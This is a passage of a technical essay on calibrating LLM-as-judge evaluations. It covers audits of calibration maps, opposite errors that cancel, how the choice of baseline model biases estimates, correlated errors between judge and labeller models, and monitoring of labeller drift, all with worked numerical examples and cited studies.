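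The margin should depend on the decision the audit is meant to support. In the synthetic example from *CJE*, the candidate leads by 0.038, so a margin of 0.05 would be too loose, because an error within it could erase the lead. With a margin of 0.038 and residuals with a standard deviation of 0.2, the audit would need about 237 labels for a perfect map to pass 80% of the time. The team has to choose the margin before it sees the residuals, since it could otherwise pick one just wide enough to pass. The current software includes a planning function for working out the size of an audit before buying labels.

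### Groups with opposite errors

More labels do not help when errors cancel. Suppose a company tests a new support assistant on two kinds of question:

| Questions | Share | Predicted label | Average label | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 60% | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.04 |
| Technical | 40% | 0.70 | 0.64 | −0.06 |
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The overall mean residual is exactly zero, so an ordinary audit would pass this model about 95% of the time, whether it used 50 labels or 50,000. An equivalence test would also pass it, and more reliably with more labels. The estimated average is right, but a manager using the calibrated scores to decide where the assistant needed work would see no difference between billing and technical answers, even though the technical answers are 0.10 worse.

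Auditing the two groups separately would probably find the problem. With 200 labels (120 for billing questions and 80 for technical ones) and a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group, the chance that at least one group fails is about 83% after correcting for two tests. This works only if the team thinks to split the questions by topic. For this reason, Landesberg and Narayan describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for full transport.

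The cancellation can be much more extreme. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, construct a case in which a judge gives half the answers a 25% probability of being right and the other half 75%. On the original task these probabilities are accurate. On a new task they are backwards, so that 75% of the low-scoring answers are right and only 25% of the high-scoring ones. The mean residual is

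0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) + 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.75) = 0

An audit that checks only the mean would pass this judge, even though the predicted probability is wrong by 0.5 at both scores. Comparing the residuals of high-scoring and low-scoring answers would reveal the reversal with a few dozen labels.

### What a gap in accuracy can prove

Afrin and Shihab use the reversed judge to test a common shortcut. A team that has calibrated a judge on one task may measure the accuracy gap, which is the difference in the share of right answers between that task and a new one, and take a small gap as a sign that the calibration carries over. In the reversed case, half the answers are right on each task, so the gap is zero. It is also zero on a new task where the original probabilities still hold. A gap of zero is therefore compatible with both perfect calibration and an error of 0.5.

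The measure of calibration error used here is stricter than the mean residual. For each predicted probability, it takes the absolute difference between that probability and the share of those answers that are right. It then averages these differences, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel. The calibration error therefore can't be smaller than the absolute value of the mean residual, but it can be much larger. A large mean residual proves that calibration is poor, but calibration can also be poor when the mean residual is small.

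A large accuracy gap doesn't prove failure by itself either, because the judge's scores may have moved with the accuracy. If the map's mean residual on the original task is zero,

calibration error ≥ accuracy gap − change in the average prediction

Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 50% on a new task and the average prediction falls from 70% to 55%. The calibration error on the new task is then at least 5 points, the gap between the average prediction and accuracy. If the average prediction also falls to 50%, the lower limit is zero, and the matching averages don't show whether the predictions are calibrated.

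Afrin and Shihab also show that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task without labels from it or an assumption about how its labels relate to the scores. Suppose the judge gives every answer on the new task the same score, and consider two cases, one where 25% of the answers are right and one where 75% are. Without labels, a method can't distinguish the two cases, so it must give the same prediction in both and will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

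One such assumption is that similar answers are equally likely to be right on both tasks. A team could then give more weight to the original task's answers that most resemble the new ones. When Afrin and Shihab tried this on real tasks, the typical weights were almost equal and the results matched those without weights. Their text features separated the two tasks almost perfectly, so there were no similar answers to emphasise. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why this reweighting can fail with text, which has too many dimensions for a simple comparison.

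### A certificate that can only reject

Afrin and Shihab turn the lower limit into a practical test by estimating each term from labelled samples and subtracting an allowance for sampling error. If the result exceeds a chosen tolerance, the test rejects the map. A lower result does not show that the map's error is within the tolerance, since the true error could be much larger than the lower limit.

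They tested this with 13 judges on eight tasks, including mathematics, summaries and code. Eight judges were small open-weight models, four were somewhat larger, and one was Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025. Each task had 40 answers. All 13 judges scored answers by Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and the eight small judges also scored answers by Llama 3.2 1B. Fitting a map on one task and applying it to another counts as one transfer, so eight tasks give 56 transfers for each judge on each model's answers, making 1,176 in total.

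The accuracy gap was a poor warning sign. Its correlation with the change in error after recalibration was 0.25 on Qwen's answers (interval −0.09 to 0.55) and only 0.09 on Llama's. The correlation on Qwen's answers had looked stronger, at 0.44, when the same labels helped to measure both the gap and the outcome. A more reliable predictor on both sets was how wrong the judge's original scores were on a few labelled answers from the new task.

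The certificate never rejected anything at the sample sizes available. With 16 labels from each task, it couldn't, because the allowances for sampling error add up to about 2.7 and an accuracy gap can't exceed 1. Afrin and Shihab also simulated larger samples from populations whose true calibration error they knew. With 1,024 labels, the allowances still add up to about 0.33, so at a tolerance of 0.10 the certificate rejects a map only if the accuracy gap minus the other terms exceeds 0.43. It rejected only 13% of the maps whose true calibration error exceeded the tolerance.

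That figure doesn't describe the power of a transport audit. The certificate infers an error from four separately estimated averages, with allowances that hold for any distribution of scores, whereas an audit measures the residuals directly. With 1,024 labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.5, which is high, an audit would detect a mean residual of about 0.044 in 80% of samples. The certificate is weak because it uses labels inefficiently, but under either test, a failure to reject a map is not grounds for approving it.

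### Sixteen labels for recalibration

Afrin and Shihab also compared two simple ways a team could use its labels from the new task to adjust the scores. Temperature scaling makes all probabilities more or less extreme. A temperature of 2, for example, turns 0.95 into 0.81 and 0.05 into 0.19. Platt scaling can also shift all the probabilities up or down.

They measured the result by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which recalibrating the judge's raw scores worsened the Brier score on the new task.

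| Correction | Labels used | Change in Brier score, Qwen's answers | Harm rate, Qwen's answers | Harm rate, Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | 24 from one other task | −0.052 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Temperature | 24 from one other task | −0.147 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Temperature | 168 from seven other tasks | −0.163 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Platt | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

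For the eight small judges, the headline comparison is between a harm rate of 0.34 using Platt scaling with labels from another task and 0.09 using temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task. This changes both the method and the source of the labels. When only the source changes, the harm rate falls from 0.34 to 0.12 with Platt scaling, but only from 0.13 to 0.09 with temperature scaling, where the two intervals overlap almost completely. Most of the headline improvement therefore comes from choosing temperature scaling, which can't shift all the scores towards the wrong task's accuracy.

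The raw scores were also easy to improve. Their average Brier score on Qwen's answers was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for every answer. Temperature scaling with 16 labels brought the average to about 0.243, barely better than predicting 50% every time. The scaling mainly made overconfident judges' scores less extreme, so a low harm rate does not mean that the scores had become informative.

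The results for better judges are more useful. The four larger open-weight judges had a raw Brier score of 0.299. A Platt map from another task worsened the score by 0.018 on average, and in 55% of transfers, while a map fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved it by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the map from another task worsened the score by 0.052, and the map fitted on new-task labels improved it by 0.052. Sonnet is only one judge, but its results suggest that using a map from another task becomes riskier as raw scores improve, because the map has less error to correct and can do more damage.

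Decisions can get worse even when the predicted probabilities improve. Afrin and Shihab accepted every answer with a predicted probability of at least 0.5. Under this rule, a Platt map fitted on the other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average loss per decision from 0.507 to 0.728 on their scale.

Afrin and Shihab tested changes of task more than changes of model. They repeated the experiment with a second model's answers, but they never fitted a map on one model's answers and applied it to the other's. Moving from mathematics to summaries probably changes a judge's errors more than an ordinary model upgrade on the same prompts. Both models that wrote the answers are very small, so their mistakes may be easier to spot than those of current systems. Each transfer had 24 test answers, so any single verdict is noisy.

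### When to recalibrate instead of auditing

Audit labels come from the new model's answers, so a team could use them to correct the estimate by adding the mean residual to the calibrated average, as prediction-powered inference does. The corrected estimate would no longer depend on the calibration holding on the new model. The table shows the typical error in the estimated level under three policies, for a team with 50 labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.2. It leaves out the error from the choice of prompts.

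| True mean residual | Always keep the old map | Audit, and correct only after a fail | Always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

Always correcting has the same typical error however wrong the old map is, because that error depends only on the number of labels. Auditing first does better when the map is right or nearly right. It does worst when the map is off by a moderate amount such as 0.05, which is large enough to matter but is missed more than half the time by an audit with 50 labels. A team without a strong reason to trust the old map should therefore correct the estimate and skip the pass/fail decision. It can still report the mean residual and its interval to show how far off the old map was.

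Sixteen labels are too few for this purpose, though they helped in Afrin and Shihab's experiment, which aimed to make individual probabilities less overconfident. For a model's average, 16 labels give a standard error of 0.05 if their standard deviation is 0.2, and 0.125 if it is 0.5, the largest possible for pass/fail labels. Also, adding the mean residual corrects only the overall average, so the billing and technical answers in the earlier example would keep their opposite errors.

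An audit is more useful when a team wants to use the calibration map where it will have no labels. Suppose the team has 40 versions of a prompt. Labelling 50 answers from each takes 2,000 labels, whether the team uses them to audit or to correct, so auditing every version saves nothing. Auditing eight versions chosen at random takes 400 labels. If all eight pass an equivalence test, the team has some reason to use the map on the other 32, but the audits could easily miss a few versions where the map is wrong. If it is wrong for four of the 40, there is a 39% chance that none of the four is among the eight, however many labels each audit uses.

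## How the choice of baseline model changes the verdict

A calibration map always passes on its own baseline, however badly the judge scores the baseline's answers, because fitting makes the residuals there average zero. Landesberg and Narayan's unhelpful model failed the Arena audit, but its mean residual would have been zero if they had fitted the map on its answers. They would then have audited the ordinary models against that map, and some of those would probably have failed.

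An audit therefore tests whether the judge's average error is the same on the target as on the baseline, however large that error is. The judge in the earlier example scores padded answers 0.25 too high and plain answers 0.05 too high. If the baseline pads every answer, the team subtracts 0.25 from every score. A new model that also pads every answer then passes, while one that writes only plain answers fails with a mean residual of +0.20, even though the judge's raw scores are more accurate for plain answers.

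### Swapping the baseline and the target

The verdict on a pair of models can depend on which one supplied the calibration labels. In this invented example, the judge gives every answer either a low or a high score:

| | Share of answers scored low | Average label, low scores | Average label, high scores | True level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Model B | 10% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

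A map fitted on model A predicts 0.30 for low scores and 0.80 for high ones. For model B it gives 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.75, so B's mean residual is 0.73 − 0.75 = −0.02. A map fitted on B predicts 0.10 and 0.80. For A it gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.45, so A's mean residual is 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10. If the team tolerates errors of up to 0.05, the map transfers acceptably when A is the baseline but not when B is.

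The two models' labels differ only at low scores, where the difference is 0.20. Each audit multiplies that difference by the target's share of low scores, which is 10% for B and 50% for A. To write this generally, call a model's average label at each judge score its label curve. Leaving out fitting error,

mean residual of B on A's map = average over B's answers of (B's curve − A's curve)

mean residual of A on B's map = average over A's answers of (A's curve − B's curve)

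If both models have the same mix of scores, the two residuals are equal in size and opposite in sign. Otherwise they can differ in size, and so can the number of labels needed to detect them. With a residual standard deviation of 0.2, an audit needs 784 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the residual of −0.02, but only about 31 for the residual of +0.10.

With one of the two models as the baseline, an audit of the mean residual can sometimes miss a difference between them no matter how many labels it uses. Suppose B's labels are 0.10 lower than A's at low judge scores and 0.10 higher at high scores, and half of B's answers score low. The differences cancel, so B's mean residual on A's map is zero. But if 80% of A's answers score low, A's mean residual on B's map is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = +0.06, which exceeds the tolerance.

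A team that only wants B's level can ignore how B's map would score A, because it estimates B's level with A's map, which puts B 0.02 too high in the table's example. B's map matters once the team ships B and makes it the new baseline. If the team later considers going back to A, it will score A with B's map. A's estimated level will then fall from 0.55 to 0.45 although A has not changed, and B's lead will look like 0.28 instead of the true 0.18.

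A's map can also fail on model C even when it passes on B and B's map passes on C. Suppose C has the same label curve as B, but half of its answers score low. A's map passes on B with a mean residual of −0.02, and B's map passes on C with a mean residual of zero. But A's map fails on C, where its mean residual is 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −0.10.

Landesberg and Narayan report the Arena audits for only one baseline model, so their results don't show how much real verdicts depend on the choice of baseline. Their data could show this, because GPT-5 labelled the answers of all five models. Using each model in turn as the baseline would give 20 audits instead of four.

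Afrin and Shihab ran their transfers in both directions, but between tasks rather than between models. They report averages over all the transfers, so readers can't tell from the averages how often transfer between two tasks did harm in only one direction. Such a pair would add one harmful and one harmless transfer to the harm rate.

### Scores the baseline never produced

The asymmetry is most severe when the baseline has no labels at some scores. Suppose every answer from model D scores high, with an average label of 0.80. An isotonic map fitted on D has no labels at low scores and stays flat there, so it predicts 0.80 for every answer. It therefore estimates model A's level as 0.80, but the true level is 0.55, so the mean residual is −0.25. A map fitted on A, by contrast, predicts 0.80 for all of D's answers, which matches their average label.

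A's true level is 0.55. The baselines B and D are both better models than A, but B's map gives an estimate that is too low (0.45) and D's map gives one that is too high (0.80). The range check would catch the problem with D before the team bought any audit labels, because half of A's scores are lower than any score D received.

The check would not detect a baseline with only a few low scores. If the team labels 50 random answers from B, only about five will have low scores. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of those five labels has a standard error of about 0.09. Only a tenth of B's answers score low, so this error adds just 0.009 to the standard error of B's own level. If half of another model's answers score low, it adds 0.045, nearly the whole tolerance, even if that model's label curve is identical to B's.

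A baseline can also produce a nearly flat map if almost all of its answers are right or almost all are wrong. In Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, about 20% of the Platt maps, each based on 24 labels from one task, were almost completely flat. They attribute this to very high or very low accuracy on that task. A team might choose its best model as the baseline because that model is in production, but a model that rarely makes mistakes provides few examples of how the judge scores them.

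### The pull towards the baseline's quality

Even a map with a good slope can underestimate how much a new model differs from the baseline. This can happen when the judge treats both models identically. Suppose it passes 90% of right answers and fails 70% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them:

| | Baseline | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 50% | 80% |
| Share that the judge passes | 60% | 78% |
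| Share right among passed answers | 75% | 92% |
| Share right among failed answers | 12.5% | 36% |

The baseline's map predicts 0.75 for an answer the judge passes and 0.125 for one it fails. For the new model, it gives 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 0.61, but the true figure is 0.80. Misclassification correction uses the judge's two error rates instead and gives (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.80.

The map fails because an answer the judge passes is more likely to be right when most answers are right to begin with. Similarly, a positive medical test is more likely to be correct where the disease is common. The new model's passed answers are right 92% of the time, but the map still predicts 75%.

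The size of the pull follows from the formulas that Chen and colleagues give for this kind of map. If the judge's error rates stay the same,

estimated quality = baseline quality + ρ² × (true quality − baseline quality)

where ρ² is the squared correlation between verdict and label on the baseline. In this example ρ² is 0.375, so the map reports 37.5% of the true difference, and 0.50 + 0.375 × 0.30 = 0.61. The same formula applies to graded scores when the labels are right or wrong, with ρ² as the share of the variation in the baseline's labels that the map explains. A perfect judge would have no pull, and a judge with no information would give every model the baseline's quality. The code experiment was close to that extreme.

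Calibration can make a comparison less accurate under these conditions. The true qualities differ by 30 points, the raw pass rates by 18, and the calibrated estimates by only 11. Calibration will still put two new models in the right order, because it shrinks their distances from the baseline by the same factor. But it will understate the difference between them, so a team may dismiss a real improvement as too small to matter.

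An audit would easily detect the error of 0.19 in this example, but ordinary upgrades are smaller and produce smaller errors. If the new model is right 55% of the time instead of 50%, the map gives an improvement of 1.9 points when the true improvement is 5. The mean residual is then 0.031, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,200 labels. A team with 100 audit labels would usually miss this error and report less than half of the true improvement.

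### What each method assumes

Both methods take something they learned on the baseline and assume that it also holds for the new model:

| Method | Assumed to stay the same | Estimate when the judge's pass rate rises from 60% to 78% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration map | the average label at each judge score | 0.61 |
| Misclassification correction | how often the judge passes right answers and fails wrong ones | 0.80 |

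Either estimate could be right. Suppose the judge passes answers that look complete and fails answers that look unfinished. If the new model writes more complete-looking answers, and these are right as often as the baseline's complete-looking answers were, its true quality is 0.61. If it solves more problems, and the judge is as accurate on both right and wrong answers as before, its true quality is 0.80. The judge's verdicts are the same in both cases, so only labels on the new model's answers can distinguish them. A few dozen would usually be enough, because the two figures are so far apart.

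When two models differ in quality and the judge is imperfect, at most one of the two assumptions can be exactly true. Both can be false, for instance if the new model's answers look more complete and its mistakes are also harder for the judge to spot.

Landesberg and Narayan tested what happens when only the share of right answers changes. They returned to the Arena preference pairs, in which one of the two answers won about 51% of the time, and changed that share in the labelled set while leaving the test set alone:

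| Winning share in the labelled set | Bias of isotonic calibration |
|---|---|
| 30% | −0.14 |
| 70% | +0.14 |

Across all the shares Landesberg and Narayan tried, the bias of misclassification correction averaged less than 0.007 in size, which they call a genuine advantage of the method. The isotonic estimates moved about 70% of the way from the true share to the share in the labelled set. This matches the formula for the pull if the judge's scores explained about 30% of the variation in the labels.

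When the shares matched, isotonic calibration was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032. But its bias grew steadily with the mismatch, at a rate where a difference of 4 or 5 points between the labelled set and the test set would cancel its advantage. Differences of that size are common between model versions, so a team that reuses an old calibration map can't assume it will get the accuracy measured with matching shares.

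However, the experiment favours misclassification correction because it changes the share of wins by choosing which pairs to include. This leaves the judge's error rates unchanged, as the method requires. A real change of model can alter the error rates too.

Chen and colleagues found signs that a judge's accuracy depends on the baseline when GPT-4o mini judged Claude Opus 4 against three other models on human preference data. The judge's estimated specificity, which is how often it agreed with people who preferred the other model's answer, was 74% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% against Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from only about 20 to 27 labelled comparisons, so some of the spread is noise. Fiedler's biology results suggest that such differences can be real.

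Suppose these rates are exact. People preferred Claude to Qwen3-235B in 45% of comparisons, and with the rates estimated for that pair, the judge would prefer Claude in 62%. If a team corrected the 62% using the Gemini 2.5 Flash comparison, misclassification correction would give 84% and a calibration map would give 58%, rather than 45%. Misclassification correction multiplies the judge's unexpected leniency by 2.3 because it divides by a J of 0.43. The map reduces that leniency for the same reason that it reduces real differences in quality.

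Afrin and Shihab tested a related method that also assumes the judge scores right and wrong answers as before. It uses the scores on a new task to estimate how the share of right answers has changed, then adjusts the old map to match. In simulations where only that share changed, the adjustment lowered the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. On real changes of task, the adjusted map was 0.023 worse than the judge's raw scores, although the unadjusted Platt map improved on them. The adjustment used only 16 scores from each new task, which may partly explain the worse result. Afrin and Shihab did not test misclassification correction itself.

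### Choosing and combining baselines

A good baseline is close in quality to the models the team expects to evaluate, because the bias toward the baseline's quality grows with the gap between them. Its answers should also cover the full range of judge scores and include enough right and wrong ones. If no single model has all these properties, a team can pool labelled answers from several.

If the team fits one map on equal numbers of random answers from models A and B, the map predicts 0.27 for low scores. This is closer to A's 0.30 than to B's 0.10 because most of the low-scoring answers come from A. The mean residuals are +0.017 on A and −0.017 on B, both well within the tolerance of 0.05. They cancel because the map preserves the pool's average, so a mean residual of zero on the pool doesn't show how well the map fits either model. Model C, which has B's label curve and A's mix of scores,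 would still fail with a mean residual of −0.083.

Pooling labelled answers from different models still pulls each model's estimate towards the average quality of the pool. Suppose the judge passes 90% of right answers and fails 70% of wrong ones, and the pool has equal numbers of answers from a model that is right 30% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time. The calibration map then estimates their accuracy at about 45% and 65%, even though both models supplied labels. Correcting each model's estimate by its own mean residual would fix this, as would a much better judge.

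Afrin and Shihab compared temperature scaling fitted on one task with temperature scaling fitted on seven, which gives indirect evidence about pooling. The pooled maps had slightly better Brier scores on average but did harm slightly more often. They were also fitted on seven times as many labels, so the small average gain may come from the extra labels rather than the variety of tasks.

With a pool of five labelled models, the team can also fit the map on four and audit the fifth, repeating this until it has left out each model once. This needs no extra labels, and the five mean residuals give a rough idea of how far off the map is likely to be on a sixth model, provided that model resembles the others.

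A team can also audit in both directions using labels it already has. Suppose it has 250 labels from A and 100 audit labels from B. The ordinary audit has only a 17% chance of detecting the mean residual of −0.02. If the team also runs the reverse audit, which counts as a second test, it fits a map on the 100 labels from B and tests it on the 250 from A. This has about an 80% chance of detecting the mean residual of +0.10, even allowing for the noise in the smaller map. A failure in this direction indicates that the two label curves differ and that A's map could fail on a model with more low scores, but it doesn't make B's estimated level any worse.

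Choosing which answers to label by their score is a more direct way to find such differences. A random sample of 100 of B's answers contains about ten low-scoring ones, and their mean residual has a standard error of about 0.063. If the team instead labels 50 low-scoring and 50 high-scoring answers, the standard error at low scores falls to 0.028. The standard error of the overall mean residual rises from 0.020 to 0.026, and the team has to weight the two groups by their true shares when it calculates that mean.

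With separate residuals for each score range, the team can also calculate the error for a different mix of scores. In the example, A's map is 0.20 too high on B's low-scoring answers and correct on the rest. The error in B's level is therefore 0.20 times the share of low-scoring answers, and it stays within the 0.05 tolerance if that share is at most a quarter. If B moves to harder prompts, the team can check the share from the judge's scores alone, but it would need new labels to confirm that the error at each score hasn't changed.

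## When the reference labels come from another model

Expert labels are expensive, so researchers often use a stronger model to produce the reference labels. Li used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5 in the Arena experiment, though they expect teams to use human raters or business outcomes in practice. A pass against such labels shows that the cheap judge agrees with the stronger model on average, but not that either model agrees with people.

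### Errors shared by the judge and the labeller

Let H be the label that the team ultimately cares about, such as the average rating from a panel of experts. The labeller's label and the calibrated judge score each equal H plus an error:

Y = H + labeller's error

f(S) = H + judge's error

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

residual = Y − f(S) = labeller's error − judge's error

The residual is the difference between the labeller's score and the calibrated judge's score, so H and any error the two share cancel out. Suppose a new model's true quality is 0.60, but the labeller gives it 0.70 because it scores polished style too highly. If the calibrated judge also gives it 0.70, the mean residual is zero and the audit passes, even though the quality estimate is 0.10 too high. More labels would only narrow the interval around zero, and the model would also pass an equivalence test.

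The table shows the four possible combinations for this model:

| Who overrates the style | Labeller's average | Calibrated judge | Mean residual | Audit | Actual error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | pass | 0.00 |
| Judge only | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 | fail | +0.10 |
| Labeller only | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 | fail | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | pass | +0.10 |

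When only the labeller overrates the style, the audit rejects a correct estimate. A team that then adds the mean residual to its estimate would move it from the correct value of 0.60 to 0.70.

Partly shared errors can also mislead. If the labeller overrates the model by 0.10 and the judge by 0.07, the mean residual is +0.03. The team would conclude that its estimate is 0.03 too low when it is 0.07 too high.

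If the labeller overrates both models by the same amount, the difference between their scores is still correct. If it overrates only the new model, the comparison can be wrong. For example, if the old model's true quality is 0.65 and the new model's is 0.60, but the labeller gives the new model 0.70, the new model appears to lead by 0.05 when it is actually 0.05 behind.

### How often models make the same mistakes

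Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, they had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement would arise even between unrelated models, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and a mistake in the answer key can cause two models to be marked wrong for the same correct answer.

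Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, where a shared base architecture added another 8 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when from different companies. Using a labeller from another company is therefore sensible, but it probably removes only part of the shared error.

Kim and colleagues then used some models' answers as the key for marking other models. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose a labeller answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and no others. If both give the same wrong answer on 12 of the remaining 20 questions, the labeller marks those 12 as right, and the weaker model scores 72% instead of 60%. A stronger model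 that gets 95 questions right, including the labeller's 80, can score at most 85%. An old labeller may therefore hide the progress of new models, and comparing its labels with those of a cheap judge that makes the same mistakes would not reveal the problem.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives more direct evidence about judges. It compares four judges with human ratings on seven sets of essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. One judge, Jev, is a classifier-like model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of verdicts and writes no text. The other three are inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, for example, the average weighted kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more) was 0.66 between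 judges and 0.31 between judges and people.

They also examined Jev's 12 most confident errors on each set, 84 in total. The three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, while independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. More expensive models from the same three companies, which a team might well choose as labellers, repeated 95% of these errors. With a second classifier-like judge, Perplexity's Decider, the inexpensive models repeated 86.5% of its confident errors, compared with the 48% expected if errors were independent.

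These figures are for Jev's confident errors, which the other judges were more likely to repeat than its less confident ones. Many of the human labels were also debatable. On the six sets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges were also given rewritten rubrics, while the raters had the original instructions, so the judges may not have known the conventions the raters followed.

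An audit can miss an error that the judge shares with the model supplying the reference labels. On a set of learners' essays, people put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the three inexpensive language models each put at most 4.2% there. Calibrating Jev to one of these models would leave both too harsh.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides some further evidence from forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation is built in, because each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the same outcome. Three forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in training.

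Using the same model as judge and labeller is even riskier. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly, the correlation between its errors was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. A panel of different labellers reduces the problem only if their errors differ. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this in fact-checking, where a whole panel may accept the same false claim. Its method flags acceptances with a high risk of shared error and checks them against evidence.

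### What the Arena and HealthBench results measure

*CJE* now describes the Arena result in its introduction as a "model-reference study, not human validation". The judge and the labeller were both OpenAI models given the same instructions. The reported 94% ranking accuracy and 95% coverage therefore measure how well the method recovered GPT-5's ratings. If GPT-5 rated a model 0.05 higher than experts would, a narrow interval that reliably contained GPT-5's average would usually miss the experts' average.

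The failed audit of the unhelpful model is easier to trust than the three passes. GPT-5 rated that model's answers far below their calibrated scores, and people would presumably also dislike answers designed to confuse them. The passes depend more on whether GPT-5 and the smaller judge share errors, which this experiment can't test.

The developers later compared judges with physicians on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. They used 29,511 records in which physicians had assessed whether a response met a criterion. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, graded the same records and gave their confidence. GPT-4o mini was overconfident by 24.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0. After calibration on 5% of the labels, the estimates were within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the result from all the labels.

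This is better evidence about human judgment than the Arena result, but the developers state several limits:

- They used their own grading procedure, which added confidence ratings.
- They counted a criterion as met only if a strict majority of physicians said so. An even split therefore counted as not met, which makes a judge that accepts such cases look more overconfident.
- They reused existing physician labels and reported a single random selection, rather than collecting new labels or repeating the test with different selections.

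The test also doesn't show how much the judges contributed. Five percent of the records is about 1,475 labels, and averaging that many independent yes-or-no labels without a judge gives a standard error of at most 1.3 points. Errors of 1.4 to 2.1 points are therefore no better than one would expect from the labels alone. Because the calibration labels came from the same collection as the final result, the test provides little evidence about whether the calibration would hold on a new model.

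OpenAI had also checked its own HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as much as doctors agreed with one another. This is compatible with the overconfidence of the two smaller models, because GPT-4.1 is a different judge, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that OpenAI had refined the criteria for it. A grader can also agree with doctors as often as another doctor would and still be too lenient on average, if most of its disagreements are on the lenient side.

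### Labellers that change over time

A model used as a labeller can change when its provider updates it or when someone edits its prompt. If its scores then fall, the product may have become worse or the labeller may have become stricter. Li separates these explanations with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers with human ratings:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 rated answers and records the labeller's average gap from the human ratings.
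2. For every five new answers from the product, the current labeller re-scores one randomly chosen anchor.
3. One test checks whether the gap on the anchors has moved from its starting value.
4. A separate test checks whether the labeller's scores for the product have fallen.
5. The team compares when the two tests raise an alarm.

Only a change in the labeller, not a worse product, can change the gap on the anchors, because those answers and their human ratings stay fixed.

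Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for steps 3 and 4 because the team looks at the results repeatedly, and each look raises the chance of a false alarm, just as auditing several models does. A Bonferroni correction would fix this only if the team knew in advance how many tests it would run. Li instead uses a test based on betting, which remains valid however often the team looks at the results.

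The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the labeller has changed. To detect a stricter labeller, it updates the stake after each re-scored anchor:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (starting gap − current gap))

Li rescales the gaps to run from 0 to 1. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results, and a limit on λ keeps the stake from becoming negative. If the labeller hasn't changed, the expression in the outer brackets averages 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average and has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Li runs ten bets, one for each direction of change in each of five qualities, and raises an alarm if any stake reaches 100. The chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period is therefore at most 10%.

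Suppose a new prompt lowers the labeller's scores by 0.15, which is 0.075 on the rescaled gap. With λ = 1.5, the stake grows by about 11% with each anchor and reaches 100 after 44 anchors, or 220 new answers. Detection takes longer in practice because individual gaps vary and a good value for λ has to be learned.

The two alarms lead to a verdict as follows, with a waiting period of 300 answers:

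| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither test | no change found |
| Anchor test only, or anchor test no more than 300 answers after the product test | labeller changed |
| Product test, with no anchor alarm up to 300 answers later | product became worse |

The waiting period is necessary because a stricter labeller lowers the product's scores too, and the product test may raise its alarm first.

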